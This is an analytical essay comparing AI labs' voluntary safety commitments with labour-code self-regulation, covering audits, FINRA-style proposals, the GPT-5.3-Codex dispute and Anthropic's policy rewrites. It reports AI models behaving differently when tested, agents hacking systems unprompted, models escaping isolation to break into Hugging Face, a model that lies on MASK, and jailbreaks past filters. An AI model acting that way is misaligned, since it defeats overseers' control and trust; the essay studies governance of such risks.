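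Governments can also do more than withhold orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a new model, Fable 5, and later lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Of the candidates, only the government has shown that it can stop a lab's sales. But Gap's suppliers knew that failing an audit could lose them orders, and a lab has less reason to change its behaviour if it cannot predict what will bring a penalty.

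### Other differences between factories and labs

Labour violations are common enough to count, but catastrophic AI failures are rare, so it could take years to tell whether a safeguard works. For example, if a safeguard cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, ten years without a catastrophe would be likely both with the safeguard (0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent) and without it (0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent).

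Rare disasters also weaken penalties that come afterwards, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If *p* is the chance that skipping a safeguard causes a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the most the lab can pay, then

expected cost to the lab = p × the smaller of H and A

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, the harm would be 500 billion dollars and the lab could pay only 100 billion. The expected harm is 500 million dollars, but the lab's expected cost is 100 million. Skipping a 200 million dollar safeguard would therefore save the lab money but leave society worse off. This supports Thomas's argument that the rules have to take effect before a release. In the meantime, regulators can count smaller failures. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, mentions AI agents that hacked computer systems without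 being instructed to. Nobody knows how well such incidents predict a catastrophe.

Testing is also less mature for AI than for buildings. The Worker Rights Consortium's *The Lesson of Rana Plaza* points out that brands' audits left out structural integrity. An engineer would have known how to check it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so even a completely independent tester could pass a dangerous one. Anthropic has also warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. But a second team with access to the same model can repeat a test exactly, so back-checks like those in Gujarat should be easier for AI than for working conditions.

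Garment workers suffer the violations they witness, which gives them a reason to complain, although they may lose their jobs for doing so. Lab staff see the test results, but they have less personal reason to speak up because most of the people a model might harm are outsiders. Staff are probably in a better position to speak up, though, because their skills are scarce; Thomas uses a million dollars a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer. The more important difference is that the people a frontier model might harm have no union to sign an agreement on their behalf. The Loop's *What can we make of transnational industrial democracy* emphasises that the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, represented workers' interests independently of business.

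There are perhaps a dozen frontier labs, compared with thousands of factories. An inspector could examine every lab closely, and an agreement would need few signatures. But Gap could drop a failing factory because many others could sew the same clothes, while governments and businesses may depend on a particular lab. Thomas also warns that each lab would have unusual political influence. A dozen labs are also far too few for a study like the one of Gap's suppliers.

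Finally, labs change their products within months. An engineer's report on a staircase stays useful for years, but a test result may not apply to the next version of a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore recommends regulating the companies that develop powerful models, as American law does in finance and insurance. Nguyen and colleagues want to certify a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring. This deals with the speed of change, but in the chemical industry outside auditors certified companies' procedures without any detectable effect on emissions. *Auditing of AI* (2024) also warns, drawing on workplace safety, that an audit can become a box-ticking exercise and create false confidence. Speed can also help, since a lab can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers far faster than a factory can strengthen its columns, though it cannot recall a model whose weights it has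 published.

### What the labour record predicts

The labour evidence supports seven conditions to varying degrees. It is strongest for penalties, where it comes from Gap, and for independent auditors, where it comes from the pollution trial in Gujarat, although that trial tested several changes together. The evidence for publishing results is only moderate. The evidence for binding competitors together and for having a forum to rule on breaches comes largely from the Bangladesh Accord, which did both at once.

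| Condition | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable requirements | Labs keep promises with dates or numbers more often than promises to reduce risk "sufficiently" | Labs keep vague promises just as often |
| An auditor not chosen or paid by the audited firm | Testers whom a third party assigns report more serious faults in the same model than testers whom the lab hires | Both report the same faults |
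| Published results | Labs fix faults faster when outsiders can read about them | Labs fix confidential findings just as fast |
| A penalty that outweighs the gain | Labs drop or rewrite promises that would cost them a major release | Labs repeatedly give up valuable releases when nobody could punish them |
| Protected witnesses | Staff with a safe way to report reveal breaches that testers missed | Staff have strong protection, but breaches still come to light by other routes |
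| Competitors bound alike | Costly promises last longer when every rival has to keep them | A lab keeps a costly promise for years while its rivals ignore it |
| A forum that can rule on breach | Outsiders obtain rulings or settlements, even over vague terms | Public criticism alone gets labs to correct breaches just as often |

Some evidence already bears on these predictions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and public verification. The founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus describes holding back the company's most capable model at the cost of "substantial revenue", which would count against the prediction about penalties if labs did it regularly. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the same prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic will let in outside evaluators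 whether or not other labs do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This would be expected if costly promises depend on competitors being bound by them too.

### Proposals modelled on financial self-regulation

The most prominent plan for holding all AI labs to the same rules is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join before it can trade securities, and members' fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA's rules. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or put it out of business, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts.

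Thomas wants Congress to create a similar body for AI. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, the lab would have to submit further results before releasing it. If the lab released the model without them, the body could suspend the model and fine the lab, and a government agency could sue if the body did nothing. Labs would help write the rules, because they know the technology best, and minor rule changes could take effect at once. The law would also exempt safety coordination from competition rules. Since every frontier lab would have to join, none would lose business to a less careful rival.

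The idea gained powerful supporters in 2026. Google adopted it in June. In July, Hassabis proposed a similar standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would oversee Google DeepMind, which he runs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

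A body with Thomas's powers would meet three of the seven conditions well, because it would bind competitors equally, could impose a serious penalty and would provide a forum to rule on breaches. It would do less to make auditors independent. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit ratings that issuers paid for before the 2008 financial crisis. They want only funders outside the industry to pay for defining what counts as safe, and public-interest organisations to run the tests. They would also require labs to commit money and access together for several years, because labs now grant access one release at a time and at their own discretion.

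Thomas proposes charging cloud and other computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, and giving independent members a majority on the board. FINRA's own board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But Thomas would also require new independent members to have the support of most industry members, so the labs could keep out anyone they expected to be strict, much as company representatives could block changes at the Fair Labor Association.

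Financial self-regulation has had serious failures, including Bernard Madoff's fraud, after which FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas thinks a dozen labs would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. Steele accepts that such a body could do part of the work but argues that it must never replace public regulation. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a constitutional question. American courts restrict the power Congress can give to private bodies, so Thomas would require government approval for every new rule.

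Under another proposal, called regulatory markets, the government would license private auditors, and labs would need an auditor's approval before releasing a model. Someone other than the labs would have to assign the auditors or check their work. Otherwise, the auditors would have the same incentive that made social auditors lenient. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* favours continuous supervision by officials instead, so that labs don't pay their own inspectors. But it warns that labs can pay much higher salaries than the public sector, a problem that industry funding is meant to solve.

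Outside testing also needs consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find. Under Google's proposal, labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Submission would become a condition of selling in the United States only once the process had been shown to work. Until then, a lab that expected to fail could choose not to submit its model.

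## Have AI labs done what they promised?

The most thorough check so far covers the White House commitments of 2023. Eight more companies joined the original seven that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests based on their wording. A company passed a test only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the commitment required. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 results, and the whole team settled the rest.

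On average the companies passed 52 per cent of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92 |
| Public reporting on models | 64 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53 |
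| Testing before release | 35 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Security of model weights | 17 |

The top score is flattering, because half the companies made no sound or image models and so passed automatically. At the bottom, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. (One version of the study gives an average of 23 per cent, because it awards Palantir full marks.)

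Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A lab could keep its weights on isolated machines, limit access to a few vetted engineers and still score zero if it told nobody. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that too much detail about a lab's defences could help a thief. The 17 per cent therefore measures how much outsiders could confirm. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to pass two of the three tests on weights, so the others could probably have said more.

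High scores can mislead too. The researchers used lenient criteria where the commitments were vague, and they gave a company credit for a good step even if its other actions worked against it. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A company could also pass for something it would have done without the commitment.

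Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, show how little a vague promise may require. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the labs, thought that such programmes arguably still met the commitment, and that most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, but weakly.

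The average of 52 per cent also combines frontier labs with companies that had little to do with frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Some of those ten hardly developed models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

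The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader in scope. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. This edition, published in July, was still the latest in early December.

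Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

These grades are for safety, so a company can fail without breaking a promise. DeepSeek, for instance, never signed the Seoul commitments. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and several are well known for their fears about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, though it might have ranked the companies in much the same order. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models,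 because those companies' customers add their own safety controls.

Like Wang and colleagues, the institute had to rely mostly on what companies disclosed. It could not verify their claims or assess how well they protected their model weights. Five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and xAI declined for the first time.

The index is most useful for facts that do not depend on the panel's opinions. According to the institute, Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had no safety framework in mid-2026. This is the plainest kind of symbolic adoption, and the Seoul text set no penalty for it. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, which means they changed those promises rather than broke them.

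### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

We can't tell from scores like these whether a lab followed its own framework in a particular case. To find out, we need to compare the framework with what the lab did.

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cyberattacks. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model to the public, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging their research.

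OpenAI put the first set of safeguards in place but was less ready with the second. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, explains that the company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a proper safeguards report would require.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore also a new California law that requires large labs to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had always meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said its tests and its experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex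 lacked this ability.

The critics' reading of the framework is the more natural one, though OpenAI's has some support. The framework does contain the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but they appear in the column that explains why High models are dangerous. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that OpenAI had called its rule ambiguous instead of admitting the lapse or changing the rule before the release.

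Even if we accept OpenAI's reading, it is doubtful that the model was exempt. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The results in its own system card pointed both ways:

- American government testers saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- OpenAI thought the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
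- The model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security firm.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model fell under it. The evidence was mixed and there was no reliable test, so OpenAI gave itself the benefit of the doubt. Even a lenient buyer applying a labour code is judging a separate company, its supplier.

### What OpenAI knew before the July break-in

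In the same system card, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to do so, but said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

Five months later, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had the autonomy OpenAI had found missing in February.

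The question was fair, though the promised safeguards might not have prevented the break-in. The framework requires them for large-scale internal use, and the break-in happened during a test in which OpenAI had deliberately loosened its controls. The February document does show that OpenAI knew its internal monitoring was inadequate and had described a similar danger in writing.

The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped development. Its framework rates a model Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts quoted in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, thought the models had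 met this definition. Johnston agreed, but noted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have covered every level of severity.

OpenAI did not answer when asked directly whether the models were Critical. It said it was carrying out a review and would publish a technical report. In August it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By 2 September it had declared another model, Astra, Critical (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). So OpenAI was willing to use its highest rating, at least after the break-in had drawn attention to its models. But we cannot tell whether it broke the promise in July, because the definition of Critical is open to interpretation and only OpenAI had the test results.

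### Google's Deep Think and xAI's limit on lying

The Midas Project has brought similar complaints against other labs. Most of what follows comes from the accuser's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

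The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When asked again, Google added that it had also run further safety evaluations and that the update had passed them. A week later the company brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which it published a separate safety document. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model.

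Google's first answer was irrelevant because the promise depended on how much performance had improved, not on whether the model was new. The second answer, if true, may mean that Google kept its promise, since the passage Gallagher quotes required it to evaluate the update but not to publish the results. The timing of Gemini 3.1 Pro is suggestive, but extra reasoning time can also raise a score greatly. Google could clear this up by giving the dates of its evaluations and naming the model it tested.

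The case against xAI is stronger. At the Seoul deadline in February 2025, it published a draft framework made up largely of placeholders. A fuller version came in August, six months late. In it, xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that separates lying from factual error. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test.

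xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. It could have written that exemption into the rule a week earlier. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, since such models often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. That looks suspicious, but one score is weak evidence, unlike the cluster of pollution readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat.

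The Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to its release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The labour record suggested that labs would keep promises with dates and numbers more often than vague ones. xAI, however, missed its promised date and exceeded its promised limit of 50, reaching 71.9. We should be careful about counting cases like this against precise promises, because breaches of them are easy to see, while a lab that promised to reduce risk "sufficiently" can almost never be shown to have broken its promise.

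### Promises kept at a cost

AI labs have kept some promises that cost them money. But any list of cases will make the labs look worse than they are, because watchdogs look for broken promises and few journalists write about a safeguard that a lab switched on as planned.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections that its policy required for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. These included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model was that dangerous, but applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users and was the first system it released with a High rating for biology.

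Such safeguards cost money and inconvenience customers. OpenAI built a similar filter to stop people using GPT-5.3-Codex for cyberattacks and tested it on deliberately difficult cases. Only 24 per cent of the answers it flagged were of the kind it was meant to catch, and the rest were false alarms. The rate in everyday use would differ, but a company that cared only about pleasing its users would not choose a filter like this.

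Some attacks also got past the filter. Testers OpenAI recruited found six jailbreaks that worked on all the sample requests they were given, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still considered the risk "sufficiently minimized", arguing that jailbreaks were hard to find and that it would detect many of the people who used them. It may have been right, but the framework doesn't specify how many jailbreaks would be too many, so OpenAI could keep this promise whatever the testers found.

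Anthropic lost a contract in early 2026 because of a dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that it had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Even a lab that keeps its promise to limit how others use its model may be unable to check what they do with it.

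Labs more rarely hold back a product altogether. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, and in June publicly released a successor with more safeguards. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 because of safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, which included "sometimes not training a model".

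These decisions probably cost both companies revenue, but it is less clear that the companies were keeping a promise. OpenAI did not cite a rule in its framework that required it to stop, and it acted the day before the labs signed the White House accord, when it had more reason than usual to look cautious. A company may also delay a model because a dangerous launch would be bad for business. We can credit the framework only if we know that the lab would have gone ahead without it.

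### Did labs keep the cheap promises more often?

The White House scores are based only on public evidence, so they can't show whether labs kept their promises about work the public can't see. Labs scored well on marking images, which is visible to the public, and badly on guarding model weights, which would have scored badly whether or not the companies did it.

Public reporting is a fairer test, because the companies had promised to publish. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 described what their main model could do, which also helps to sell it. Only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These evaluations take time and expertise, and the results may put customers off. The commitment let companies leave out dangerous details and applied only to models more powerful than existing ones, so some of the other 11 may have had a valid reason not to publish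 them. Even so, the gap between 16 and five is the best evidence that companies kept the easier promise more often.

Information sharing followed the same pattern. All 16 companies met the criterion of joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

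Cost is harder to separate from visibility, but GPT-5.3-Codex offers one comparison. The framework required safeguards against both misuse of the model and misalignment inside the company. Customers and hostile outsiders would test the misuse safeguards from the first day, while only OpenAI's staff could see how well the misalignment safeguards worked. OpenAI built an elaborate system against misuse and admitted that its monitoring for misalignment was inadequate. Suppliers under labour codes made a similar choice when they installed fire exits but did not improve union rights.

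Cost alone does not explain the labs' record, since both Anthropic and OpenAI paid for biological safeguards. These made their products more expensive to run and sometimes more annoying to use, but the labs could still sell them. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face break-in had exposed the danger, introducing monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin.

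When outsiders can't see whether a lab has kept a promise, the evidence depends largely on what the lab chooses to reveal. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in February only because OpenAI had published both its rule and, in the system card, an admission that its monitoring fell short. If OpenAI had left out the admission, its record would have looked better.

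## What happens when a promise becomes costly to keep?

A lab that finds a safety promise too burdensome can rewrite it instead of breaking it, because the lab wrote the promise itself. Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Gallagher considers the original policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier lab had made. Anthropic publishes every version, so outsiders can see what it changed.

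### From a duty to pause to a duty to report

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version as a public commitment to "a concrete framework" that would evolve over time. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for their level.

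The first revisions were small, but several loosened rules that Anthropic had found hard to meet. Anthropic (2026) keeps a log of such changes. In October 2024 the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because it thought rushed tests were worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

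In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under the level 3 standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. It argued, plausibly, that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to jailbreak the model than to steal it. But because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's security would have met the earlier requirement.

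Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general duty to pause.

| Duty | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Do not train or deploy a dangerous model without the required safeguards | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures | The same, but "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
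| Safeguards once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least enough security to stop theft by states | Security research, detailed logs and alignment tests; security against states is a recommendation for the whole industry | The same, with a new definition of the threshold |
| Reporting | Release key information about tests and safeguards | Publish a risk report every three to six months | The same, and disclose when the public version leaves something out |
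| Staff who see the full report | Not specified in these terms | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Outside review | Seek advice from experts | Required if a highly capable model's report is heavily redacted | Also required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it |

The new conditions for a pause leave a large gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition applies if three labs are within months of each other and one of them has weak safeguards, so Anthropic has no duty to wait in the situation where it would lose the most by waiting.

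The older rule, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), allowed temporary measures if the company could not put level 3 safeguards in place immediately, provided those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 also improved the reporting rules by requiring risk reports to cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

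*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Version 2.2 of its safety policy would have required Anthropic to secure a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress against theft by states before training or deploying it. We can't say that the old rule would have stopped the company in November, because Anthropic has redefined the threshold several times. But the new rule allowed it to keep developing models without that level of security.

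### Why Anthropic gave up the general duty

Anthropic's official reason was competition. It argued that if one lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

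Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

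Anyone at Anthropic who judged that a model had crossed the line would therefore have been telling the company to stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that such an ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like.

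This resembles audit capture, except that the testers worked for the company they were judging and could have halted its main business. Karnofsky concludes that a penalty this severe distorts the assessment that triggers it. Gap's penalties also gave factories more reason to hide violations, but Gap kept the penalties and treated concealment as a serious violation. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and let an outsider decide whether a model had reached the threshold for pausing.

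If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should have become more candid after February. Its November announcement fits that prediction, because by then it could admit to meeting the threshold without having to pause. But it made the admission in a share prospectus, and investors can sue over important omissions, so the new policy may not be why it disclosed this.

Anthropic's August risk report is a less flattering test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the published report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards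 thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The result was close enough that even a slight preference for one answer could have decided it.

Karnofsky also offers some evidence that the old promise had worked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons without something like the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to build the filters into products, handle complaints and refuse exemptions, and the public target helped make them cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. This is the judgement of one insider who helped design these policies, but it suggests that a promise can change a lab's behaviour while the target is ambitious but still achievable.

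### Was it ever a commitment?

Some critics had expected the change. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that labs would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some critics said people had made career decisions because of it.

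Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed revision if other labs did not follow similar rules. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also did not believe that any frontier lab would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the pause was never a reliable promise, and he and the critics disagree mainly about whether Anthropic was honest about that.

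Critics are right that a company isn't bound by a rule it can suspend at once. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. By contrast, brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord were bound for five years by an agreement with unions, which could take them to arbitration. Even without an outside party to enforce its promises, a lab could make them firmer by giving six months' notice before weakening any of them.

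Still, rewriting a rule in public is better than some other ways of escaping it. In the same month, OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own rule ambiguous. Anthropic changed its policy before it had declared the threshold met, and gave its reasons. That allowed others to object. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the abandoned commitments as a matter of trust, and Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused labs that weakened their pause commitments of "moving the goalposts".

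A company that strains the meaning of a strict promise can leave it published while doing something looser, which is a form of decoupling. Openly revising the promise is more honest, and customers and legislators can respond to the change. The choice makes no difference, however, to someone harmed by an unsafe model. Anthropic also took little legal risk by rewriting its policy, since it had published a separate document to comply with California's law.

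### Permission to follow a careless rival

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes an exception that lets the company lower its safeguards if another lab releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other lab's. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these terms may change.

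Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones, but it did not attach OpenAI's conditions. In 2023, METR had suggested a stricter escape clause that would require any lab using it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone, because a lab may spend a long time unable either to show that its models are safe or to prove that they are dangerous.

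The argument for these clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without filters, a criminal can use that one, and OpenAI's filters annoy its customers without stopping many attacks. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because if a lab's own model might sabotage its research, another lab's carelessness does not make that model safer.

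Even for misuse, the clauses could lower standards across the industry. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 40 per cent. OpenAI could cut its own rate to 50 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. A third lab with the same clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own filter. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each lab decides whether it has met that condition.

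### Why each lab might race

Two labs can both want restraint and still abandon it. In an invented example, labs A and B compete for $20 billion in profits, and each chooses whether to race or hold back. If they make the same choice, they get $10 billion each. If only one races, it gets $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both labs. Each expects to lose $3 billion from this risk if one lab races and $6 billion if both do. The table gives A's result first, in billions of dollars.

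| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| **A races** | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

A earns three billion dollars more by racing than by holding back, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with four billion each, although they could have had 10 billion each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than three billion dollars for racing would make holding back the better choice for both.

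Labs that face the same choice repeatedly might do better, because each can threaten to race if the other does. But the threat works only if each can see what the other is doing, and a lab can train a model in secret for months. The second condition in Anthropic's current policy amounts to an offer to hold back if every close rival does, so Anthropic no longer has to hold back under that condition if even one of them races.

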